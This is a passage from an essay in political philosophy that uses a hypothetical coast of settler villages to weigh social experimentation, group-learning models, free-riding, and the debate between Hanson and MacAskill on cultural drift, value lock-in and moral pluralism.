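In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial because its conclusion adds very little to its assumptions. A big enough crowd contains many copies of the best solver, so the group of "best" individuals consists of identical solvers who all get stuck in the same places. A big enough random group almost certainly contains every kind of solver, and Hong and Page assume that for any solution short of the best, some kind of solver can improve on it.

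Thompson seems right, and it would be a mistake to cite the theorem as proof that diverse groups do better in real life. But the theorem does identify a condition the governor should worry about. If all the settlers went to the same schools and read the same scripture, there may be bad arrangements that none of them knows how to improve, however many villages they start.

A simpler and more useful result about forecasting is that the squared error of the average forecast always equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose three settlers predict a harvest of 60, 80 and 100 sacks per household, and it turns out to be 90. Their squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average about 367, and the variance of their forecasts is about 267. The average forecast of 80 therefore has a squared error of only 100. Gaus infers that a society will often lose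 accuracy if everybody adopts the same way of predicting, even the best available one. The result can be applied to harvests because the settlers can all count the sacks afterwards.

### Trials that share their luck

We can calculate the value of independence by assuming that each village's result follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 5 independent villages has an expected result 1.16 standard deviations above average. This rises to 1.87 for 20 villages and 2.51 for 100, so going from 20 villages to 100 adds slightly less than going from 5 to 20.

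Now suppose the villages share some of their luck, perhaps because they copied the same constitution or obey the same church. We can write the result of village i as

Xᵢ = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

Here C is the luck that all the villages share, Zᵢ is the village's own luck, and ρ is the correlation between any two villages' results. C and Zᵢ are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because shared luck affects every village equally and averages 0, the expected best result is the figure for independent villages multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.707, so the best of 100 villages is expected to reach only 0.707 × 2.51 = 1.77.

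| Number of villages | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 | Correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 villages are worth about as much as 16 independent ones. At 0.9 they are worth less than three. The hundreds of kibbutzim all went through the same crisis, so they count as far fewer independent trials. The economist Robin Hanson worries that cultures around the world are losing variety in a similar way.

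The bell curve is symmetrical, so the worst of 20 independent villages has an expected result 1.87 standard deviations below average. Its members live with that result at least until they give up or leave.

The governor also has to recognise the best village, and some villages will look good only because they have better soil. If such luck varies as much as the arrangements' real merit, the best-looking of 20 villages will appear to be 2.64 standard deviations of merit above average, but half of that will be luck. Trying each arrangement in several villages would average out some of the luck, but leave fewer arrangements to compare.

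The best way to divide the 50 villages depends on how much luck varies compared with merit. If luck varies twice as much as merit, the governor can expect to pick an arrangement with a merit of 1.15 after trying ten arrangements in five villages each, but only 1.01 after trying 50 arrangements in one village each. If luck varies only as much as merit, trying 50 arrangements is better, with an expected merit of 1.59 compared with 1.40 for trying ten.

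### Hearing too much from the neighbours

These calculations leave out the main advantage of contact between villages, which is that they can adopt what has worked elsewhere. Zollman (2007) used a computer model in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* to study how much scientists should hear about one another's results.

Applied to the coast, the model has a few villages choosing between an old custom that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds either slightly more or slightly less often. The new custom actually succeeds 50.1% of the time. Each village starts with a random credence that the new custom is better. In every round it follows whichever custom it prefers 1,000 times, then updates its credence using its own results and those of the villages it hears from. If all the villages go back to the old custom, nobody collects more evidence about the new one,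 so the mistake becomes permanent.

When every village hears from every other, a run of unlucky results can put them all off the new custom at once. If they form a ring, each hearing from only two neighbours, bad news reaches fewer of them, and some village will probably keep the custom long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that the less connected groups were more often right but took longer to agree.

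Something like this may have happened in medicine. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, because his stain does not show the relevant ones well. Most researchers then abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and few took it seriously again until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published evidence for it.

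Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a wider range of parameter values. They found that hearing from fewer members helps only when learning is hard, because the group is small, each round produces little data and the two options are almost equally good. With ten members and 1,000 tries per round, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable once the better option's success rate reached 0.51, and it had no advantage at 0.525.

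In a group of 100, with the success rate back at 0.501, the ring always reached the right answer and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group. If each round takes a harvest, the settlers should prefer to share their results with the whole group.

Hearing less may still help the villages on the coast, since there are only 50 of them, each produces perhaps one clear result in a generation, and the decent arrangements may be nearly equal in merit. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody really knows which communities resemble which models. They also discuss models in which more communication is better, either because members often test the option they think is worse or because some members only want to persuade the others. Robert Owen might have been one of these persuaders, and a village that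 heard only his account of New Lanark would have learned little.

Villages can also keep testing a new custom by being stubborn. Rosenstock and colleagues describe later work in which Zollman found that agents with more extreme initial beliefs preserve a useful variety of opinion for a while. But villages that are both stubborn and isolated may go on disagreeing long after there is enough evidence to settle the question. Wu and O'Connor (2022) similarly warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps different approaches in use can also stop a community from settling quickly on a successful one.

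*Better than Best*, a conference paper on simulated problem-solvers, suggests a way for villages to keep communicating without all copying the same neighbour. Some agents always copied the best solution they could see, while others copied a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own. The second kind gained no more in any one round, but did better in the long run because the group kept exploring. A village might therefore study any neighbour that is doing well, instead of copying the most successful one as others do.

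### Waiting for someone else to try it

A village may prefer not to experiment if it can copy its neighbours. Suppose a trial uses 2 units of a village's resources and has an even chance of finding an arrangement worth 6 units to any village that adopts it. A village on its own should run the trial, because it can expect to gain 3 − 2 = 1 unit. But if the village next door is already running a trial, it can wait and copy any success, for an expected gain of 3 units. Running a second trial would raise the chance of at least one success to three quarters, but the village that ran it would expect to gain only 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 units. So it waits, and the two villages together can expect 4 units, when they could have expected 5 if both had run trials.

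In a model by the economists Steven Callander and Bård Harstad (*Experimentation in Federal Systems*, 2015), districts with different preferences decide whether to experiment and which policy to try. If they decide separately, they choose policies that their neighbours will find hard to use, in order to discourage free-riding.

To see why, suppose each village designs its trial to suit itself so closely that a success is worth only 3 to the other. If one village runs a trial, the other now gets 1.5 by waiting and 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 − 2 = 1.75 by running its own as well, so both run trials. Together they get only 3.5, less than when one ran the only trial and the other copied it, even though an observer would see more variety and might take it as a sign of healthy experimentation.

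Callander and Harstad propose that districts experiment first and that the central government then impose a common policy. Each district wants its own policy to be the one imposed, so it has a reason to choose one that the others could accept. That may be a good way to regulate fisheries, but on the coast the governor would eventually abolish every way of life except one. Paying for trials would be better. In the first version of the example, a payment of slightly more than 0.5 per trial would persuade each village to run one.

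People who believe in their way of life don't need to be paid to try it. The founders of the kibbutzim thought equal sharing was right, so they had no reason to wait for others to test it. Free-riding is a bigger problem for practices that people adopt only for their results, such as a new system of crop insurance. The problem with committed believers is getting them to admit that a trial has failed.

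### How well Gaus's model fits

In *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, Neufeld and Watson (2018) complain that Gaus gives hardly any concrete examples of The Choice. The few they found mostly involve twentieth-century communist movements. They list reforms that a follower of the philosopher John Rawls might want in the United States, including public funding of election campaigns, universal health care and limits on inheritance. All of these seem both to make the country more just immediately and to bring it closer to Rawls's ideal, a democracy with widespread property ownership.

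Gaus cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules of real institutions depend heavily on one another, so changing one rule can lead to a very different outcome. This is good evidence that the landscape is somewhat rugged, but it doesn't show how rugged. The governor would need to know that to say how many villages are enough.

Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, argues that Gaus's model does not correspond to any contemporary theory of justice. In Stone's view, it does not fit even Nozick's libertarianism, because libertarians judge a society only by how far it is from their ideal and have no separate measure of justice that could rise while the society moved away from that ideal. If Stone is right, Gaus has refuted a position that nobody holds. But the case for many trials would still stand, because a village can get stuck at 5 without having any ideal in mind.

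Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, asks where the scores for justice come from. He compares them with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income into one score for each country. Somebody had to decide how to combine them. Gaus's model needs a similar decision about liberty, equality and everything else that matters to justice, but Gaus leaves it inside what Wiens calls a black box.

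Wiens also thinks that the Open Society, Gaus's name for the diverse society he favours, is a kind of ideal. Gaus in effect ranks societies by how well they accommodate different outlooks and keep people cooperating, and recommends the one that does best. Somebody who cared most about holiness would rank them differently. Neufeld and Watson find the society Gaus recommends very similar to the one Rawls wanted.

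Gaus replies that different models are useful for different purposes, and that he meant his to allow each perspective its own scores. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of how one person or like-minded village searches for justice. But 50 villages with different perspectives will produce 50 sets of scores, and the model includes no way to combine them.

### Whose score counts

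This problem doesn't arise in the models of group learning, because everyone in them uses the same scale. Zollman's agents all recognize the same outcomes as successes. Hong and Page's problem-solvers agree on the value of every option, which Gaus thinks is too strong an assumption in most moral and political contexts.

The 200 families disagree about this. A family that cares most about independence might give a common fund with open accounts a score of 2 instead of 8, because the neighbours would take its grain and read its ledger. By that family's scores, the village at 5 is already at the top, not stuck on a low hill. Neufeld and Watson make the same point about utilitarianism and Rawls's theory. They think that climbing one theory's mountain would fairly soon mean climbing down the other's.

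Suppose 20 villages run independent trials, and then everyone on the coast adopts the arrangement that scores highest on Equality. The expected gain on Equality is 1.87, and the expected gain on Independence is 1.87 multiplied by the correlation between the two views' scores. Supporters of Independence can therefore expect a gain of 0.93 if the correlation is 0.5, no gain if it is zero, and a loss of 0.93 if it is −0.5. In the last case, running more trials would increase their expected loss, because it would help Equality's supporters find an arrangement that scores even higher on Equality.

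Even at −0.5, both sides could expect to gain 0.93 by adopting the arrangement with the highest average of the two scores. But to average the scores, they would need an exchange rate between Equality and Independence, which they don't have.

Each side could also adopt its own favourite, and then 20 trials would be worth 1.87 to both. This is a good reason to let villages choose for themselves, and it doesn't require a shared scale. It is also more modest than the hope that trials will reveal which values are best, because a village that cares about equality would mainly learn how to achieve it.

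Villages with different values can still learn some of the same things from a trial. Almost everyone wants fewer children to die, so a village that halves its infant deaths has found something that all the others can use. The models apply well to discoveries like this, but less well to questions such as whether fellowship is worth the loss of privacy, because people who share a fund for ten years may come to care more about fellowship. Zollman's agents count successes the same way whichever option they choose, but a family in the commune that reports a successful trial may be using a different standard of success from the one it had when it arrived.

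## What should decide between the trials: argument, migration or survival

However many villages run trials, the coast still needs some way to settle which arrangements spread. People could argue about the results until they persuade one another. Families could move to whichever village they like best. Or everyone could wait and see which villages grow and which die out. These three selectors can pick different winners from the same trials. Suppose three villages started with 200 families each, and their records after twenty years look like this:

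| | Villages that copied its rules after a debate | Families gained or lost through moving | Families gained or lost through births and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commune | 12 | −20 | 0 |
| Harbour town | 3 | +150 | −10 |
| Chapel village | 0 | −30 | +200 |

The commune has won the argument, the harbour town has attracted the most people, and the chapel village has grown the most.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, would mostly trust argument to decide between the trials. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that argument has done much to change people's values. He thinks shared norms used to improve because cultures with worse ones died out.

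### MacAskill's case for reflection

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls for political experimentation and more cultural diversity, but he doesn't want the fastest-growing society to win by default. He writes that neither higher fertility nor faster economic growth makes a society morally superior. He thinks people improve their moral views mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and by using these to persuade others. His ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good life is. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps such as settling other stars. Hanson quotes the main passages in a review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

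The best reason to rely on argument is that it lets people ask why a village is doing well. A critic can point out that the harbour town is rich because of its harbour, or that the chapel village keeps its children by never telling them about anywhere else. Counting arrivals or births would not reveal either fact.

The typical error is to mistake conformity for persuasion. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of Mormon polygamy. The US government pressed the Mormon Church hard to end the practice, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Someone who looked only at what they believe now might conclude that they had thought the question over and changed their minds.

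### Why reflection may not bring agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power would, even under good conditions, come to accept the correct view of what makes the future good and also act on it. People with very different outlooks agree today about the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. If technology let them design whole lives, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. Their Forethought essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place are still close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

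Past moral progress is only weak evidence that people will converge on the truth. Many societies have moved towards liberal values, but modern people grew up with these values and naturally see the change as an improvement. The change may also have causes that won't last. Perhaps industrial societies do better economically when they are liberal, or countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform. And some things have arguably got worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. These animals cannot protest, strike or persuade others, which is how oppressed people won many of their rights.

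Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help people reason better about ethics and make fewer factual mistakes. But people who start from different values and reflect in different ways might still reach different conclusions without making any mistakes. They might also ignore the conclusions. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after ages of reflection, you would see no reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's.

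The problem arises whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may seem alien to most people. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it, in which case people may prefer not to learn which acts are wrong. Others think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case people may learn the truth and carry on as before. If there are no such facts, nothing leads people who start with different views to agree. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are the most pleasant.

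Greater wealth would not necessarily make people act on the truth either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, although their wealth of about $16 trillion would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. That is less than one might expect if the very rich ran out of things to buy for themselves and spent the rest on doing good.

These are good reasons not to expect complete agreement. But Moorhouse and MacAskill set a very demanding standard. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, so even small disagreements can lead to a much worse future. The families need much less from argument. If a debate convinces people on the coast that no commune should keep everything a departing member owns, it has been useful, even if they still disagree about the best life.

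### Letting people move

Migration is a good way to find out which places suit which people. A labourer who would lose any debate with a scholar can still leave. People who move also live with the consequences if they choose badly, so they have a stronger reason to be honest with themselves than people who only vote or give speeches.

The most attractive village doesn't necessarily have the best values, though people often assume it does. Families may be moving to the harbour town for its wages, just as many engineers left the kibbutzim for better pay. The newcomers may also change what attracted them. In the table, they make up 150 of the town's 340 families, so they have 44% of the votes if each family has one.

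Even if moving were free and everyone ended up where life was best for them, the coast as a whole could still be much worse than it might have been. In the Forethought essay's chapter on self-interest, Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that people who wanted wealth only for themselves and their families have made humanity vastly richer, because trade usually benefits both sides. But they doubt that moral value works the same way. People may neglect things that are good without being good for anyone in particular, which on some views include nature and beauty. They may also benefit themselves by creating beings whose lives are bad, such as digital servants. In the harbour town, a caged hen can't move to a village that would treat her better, and neither can a child who hasn't been born.

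### Hanson on cultural drift

A way of life that cannot raise or recruit another generation will end, however good it is. Waiting to see which villages survive also tests customs that nobody thought to question, including useful ones that nobody can explain. In Hanson's view, humanity used to rely on this kind of test and has accidentally broken it. He gives the argument in *Our Big Oops*:

1. People copy one another's behaviour, and cultures with behaviour that helps them survive spread at the expense of the others.
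2. This works only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough pressure on the unfit ones, compared with how fast circumstances and cultures change. Hanson compares it to driving. A driver who goes too fast on a winding road, with slow reactions and poor grip, will eventually leave the road.
3. Some behaviour is easy for individuals or firms to vary, such as how a factory makes shoes. Other behaviour is hard to vary alone because everyone enforces the same norm. Only competition between whole cultures can select among norms of this kind.
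4. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which were reluctant to change. The population took about a thousand years to double. War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures that had gone wrong, and their neighbours replaced them.
5. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. Nations absorbed the peasant cultures, and their elites have merged into a single global culture. Activists push for changes that have little to do with survival, and peace and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die.
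6. Shared norms therefore drift away from what would help a culture last, while technology and business keep improving.

Some of this drift may be random, and some may be a return to foragers' habits, such as more leisure, travel and promiscuity, and less work, war and religion.

Hanson's main evidence for drift is falling fertility. He also finds it plausible that drift explains rising mental illness and drug addiction, complicated laws, and overspending on education and medicine. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak soon and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years, and he thinks they could dominate the world in a few centuries, as Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire.

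The arithmetic is right, since a group of 300,000 that doubled every twenty years for three centuries would reach almost ten billion. But the forecast depends on the children staying in the group. The chapel village grew from 200 families to 370 in twenty years. At that rate, it would outnumber the other 49 villages combined in about 130 years, if the others grew only by taking in people who left it. If half of each new generation left, it would stay at 200 families. A larger chapel village might also split, and some of its members might become more liberal.

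Apart from fertility, the evidence is weak. Mental illness and drug addiction have many possible causes, and Hanson offers no measurements of how well peasant cultures' norms worked. Still, his argument doesn't need every example. A norm shared by the whole world is plausibly harder to test than one that a few villages have given up.

In *Beware Moral Confidence*, Hanson adds that people could reduce the drift by being less sure of their morals. We usually recognise that our food, laws and buildings suit our circumstances and partly reflect chance, but we treat our morals as truths that the universe has revealed to us. This confidence helps a culture defeat its rivals. But Hanson compares a culture that eliminates all its rivals to predators that kill all the prey on their island, because it loses the variety that future generations would need to adapt.

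### How much variety is left

Hanson counts cultures, while economists have tried to measure how much people differ within them. In *Cultural Evolution*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) describe three forces that shape cultures. Parents pass on traits that adapt to their surroundings over generations, people pick up traits from their contemporaries, and selection favours some traits over others. They find support for their predictions in folklore, music, images of common concepts, and the spread of people's norms and attitudes. Societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are still more culturally diverse, even though sharing an environment and norms makes people more alike.

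*Roots of Cultural Diversity* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains how they measured diversity. As humans spread from East Africa, each group that moved on took only some of the traits of the group it left. Ethnic groups averaged 87 motifs in their folklore and 76 features in their music, but a group living 10,000 km farther from East Africa than another had 59 fewer motifs and 10 fewer musical features. In surveys of people born in Europe to immigrant parents, those whose ancestral homelands were farthest from East Africa also gave answers that varied 27% less, relative to the average, than those whose homelands were nearest.

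This research compares places rather than periods, so it doesn't test Hanson's claim that the world has lost most of its cultures. It does show that counting cultures can miss a lot of variety, and Galor and colleagues cite work finding that most cultural diversity lies within ethnic groups. Hanson could reply that variety within a group doesn't help with norms that the whole group enforces. For example, a village with many kinds of folk tale may have only one kind of marriage. The research also suggests that a coastal settlement founded by a small party from one village will probably begin with fewer customs than that village had.

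### Fitness is not goodness

The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks who should see drift as a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection has worked as it should. Hanson's fears about losing liberal values and innovation, on this view, are those of someone inside the threatened culture. In a reply under the post, Hanson agrees that the point is to save things we value, and describes the outside view as a way to get people to see that their culture is under threat.

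He also argues in *Our Big Oops* that people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need to have descendants. That is true, but it makes survival a condition for achieving other goals, not a measure of how good those goals are. The chapel village's population figures would look the same whether it survived because its members are kind to one another or because they beat anyone who tries to leave.

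Growth can also favor patient people. Those who care about future generations may save more and have more children than those who mainly care about themselves, so their values may spread. If one village's wealth grows by 3% a year and another's by 1%, the ratio of the first village's wealth to the second's will grow about fiftyfold over two centuries. But the Forethought essay points out that patient people aren't necessarily altruistic, since they may be saving to build bigger shrines to themselves.

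*Considerations on Cultural Drift* raises a separate objection to the forecast of decline, calling the step from a shrinking population to failing innovation the weakest part of Hanson's argument. Hanson relies on economic models, but Charles Jones, who developed one of them, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading researchers on cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Boyd says he would worry more if there were only 100,000 people left. Hanson accepts that cheap enough human-level AI could keep the economy growing, though it would not correct the drift in norms.

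People can also correct some errors without waiting for a culture to die. Farmers can breed better crops after one bad harvest, and a government that notices a falling birth rate can make it easier to raise children. Hanson's argument is strongest for errors that people don't recognise, or that their norms prevent them from fixing. He considers the possible remedies and finds serious obstacles to all of them. Children in unusual communities tend to join the mainstream unless the community is very insular, and most people hate insular communities. Governments that tried to redesign their cultures often failed, sometimes terribly. Hanson says that more poverty, war and disease might restore selection, but would do severe harm. It would be strange to let children on the coast starve in the hope that later generations would have better norms.

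### Who protects the variety

MacAskill and Hanson both want a variety of values to survive, but they disagree about what threatens it. MacAskill fears lock-in, when nobody can revise or displace the ruling values any longer. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his description of how a group might use advanced AI to take over the world. The AI systems could enforce the group's values indefinitely because they can copy themselves and make backups. Competition could also leave one culture in control, even if nobody planned it.

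MacAskill therefore thinks that people can't simply leave cultures to compete. He suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from dominating a market. People then have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox".

Hanson replies that living for ever doesn't keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, clubs and cities can outlive their founders, and their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep changing it. MacAskill's remedy worries him more, because a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit the growth of nations, could impose its own values and would probably produce uniformity much faster than competition would. He suspects that many people support such controls because they think they already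 know the best values and fear those values would lose.

Suppose the governor forbids any village to have more than 1,000 families, to stop the chapel village from taking over the coast. A governor who can break up the chapel village can also break up any village that criticises the governor. This is a serious objection to MacAskill's remedy, but Hanson has a similar problem. He thinks splitting the world into many small, insular cultures would help, but admits this would be hard to enforce. Both need an authority that can protect losing cultures without choosing the winners. A size limit would be less dangerous if the villages agreed on it before anyone knew which of them would grow, and if an independent court applied it, than if the governor could change it at will.

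### Trading without agreeing

If reflection leaves people divided, they may still be able to trade. In an example from the Forethought essay, Annie thinks recycling is very important, while Bob cares much more about litter. Bob starts recycling, and in return Annie stops dropping litter. Both think the world is better for it. On a larger scale, people with ordinary moral views might get the whole Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians gets all the other galaxies within reach. Each group could get nearly everything it wanted.

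Trade works best when people care about different things, or when one use of resources satisfies several views. Someone who values bliss and someone who values wisdom could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Trade works badly when people want to use the same thing in incompatible ways. Two villages that worship different gods would not want to share a temple, but either could easily make a deal with a village that mainly wants to preserve the forest, even though they have less in common with it than with each other.

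Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Delegates in an imaginary parliament can follow a rule against threats, but real people may carry them out. Suppose that, on Bob's view, a unit of resources spent well adds 1 unit of value, while a unit spent on cruelty subtracts 20. If people spend 95% of all resources well and 5% on carrying out threats, the average value per unit is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so Bob would think it better if none of it existed.

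Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into threats and are unsure whether any legal system that reliably prevented them would be stable and acceptable to everyone. Trade can also fail if a majority bans something that only a minority values, or if a few people hold all the power, since the correct moral view may then have nobody to bargain for it. Even so, they think trade offers a more realistic route to a very good future than universal agreement. In his 2022 book, MacAskill thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

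Trade isn't really a way to choose between values, though, because people who already have something to offer gain the most from it. For example, a village that stole the best land could make excellent bargains with the villages it robbed.

### Keeping options open

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill suggests that people can aim for a good position without knowing where they should end up. He calls this position viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, teenagers who don't know what they want to do can still see that a good education will be useful, and travellers lost in the wilderness can climb a hill to look around. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia.

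MacAskill rejects utopianism because every generation has designed perfect societies that later seemed dreadful. He also thinks Popper's recommendation to solve the most urgent problems one at a time isn't enough. He expects AI far more capable than people to create many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to decide which to tackle first. He instead proposes aiming for viatopia, a society that might have wealth, scientific knowledge, little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. It would keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and organise debates so that better arguments win.

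This is sensible advice for the coast. Almost any village would benefit from a library, a store of grain and a treaty with its neighbours. But people who value commitment lose something by keeping their options open. The commune's members might think fellowship depends on nobody keeping a farm to go back to. MacAskill also wants the structures of viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which brings back the lock-in paradox. And someone still has to decide when the debate has gone on long enough, and people with different values will judge that differently.

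### Living together without converging

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to wait for agreement. They challenge what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time and information and were free from bias. They compare it to the axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They prefer to treat disagreement as permanent and ask "How can we live together?"

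Leibo and colleagues, borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, compare society to a quilt that people keep sewing together from different patches. Courts, parliaments, traffic rules and habits of compromise hold the quilt together, and people can use them without sharing deep values. Someone may obey a court because its procedure seems fair, because the police will enforce the ruling, because the system benefits them, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues think AI should likewise follow the norms of the community it serves instead of one supposedly universal set of values. For example, a joke may be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant. They also want many overlapping authorities to govern AI, so that no person, company or machine gains overwhelming power.

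Leibo and colleagues share some of Hanson's doubts about deliberation. They cite research showing that people often depend on customs without understanding why they work, and think it is generally hard to tell important rules from silly ones. If so, a clever settler might persuade people on the coast to give up a custom that was preventing feuds without their knowing it. But Leibo and colleagues mainly want to stop conflicts between cultures from tearing society apart, whereas Hanson worries that cultures no longer compete hard enough.

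Leibo and colleagues deny that this is relativism. They think people can study rigorously which institutions prevent violent conflict, and they defend condemning extreme acts such as war crimes as a practical way to protect coexistence, not as a timeless truth. This works well for disputes between the commune and the harbour town, which can share a court without agreeing about property. It works less well for a village whose slaves are too frightened to rebel, because leaving the village alone might keep the coast more peaceful than freeing them would. They mention the US federal government's enforcement of school desegregation as a case of people obeying a law they disliked. But that enforcement provoked furious resistance, and the best reason for it was that segregation was unjust, not that ending it would keep the peace.
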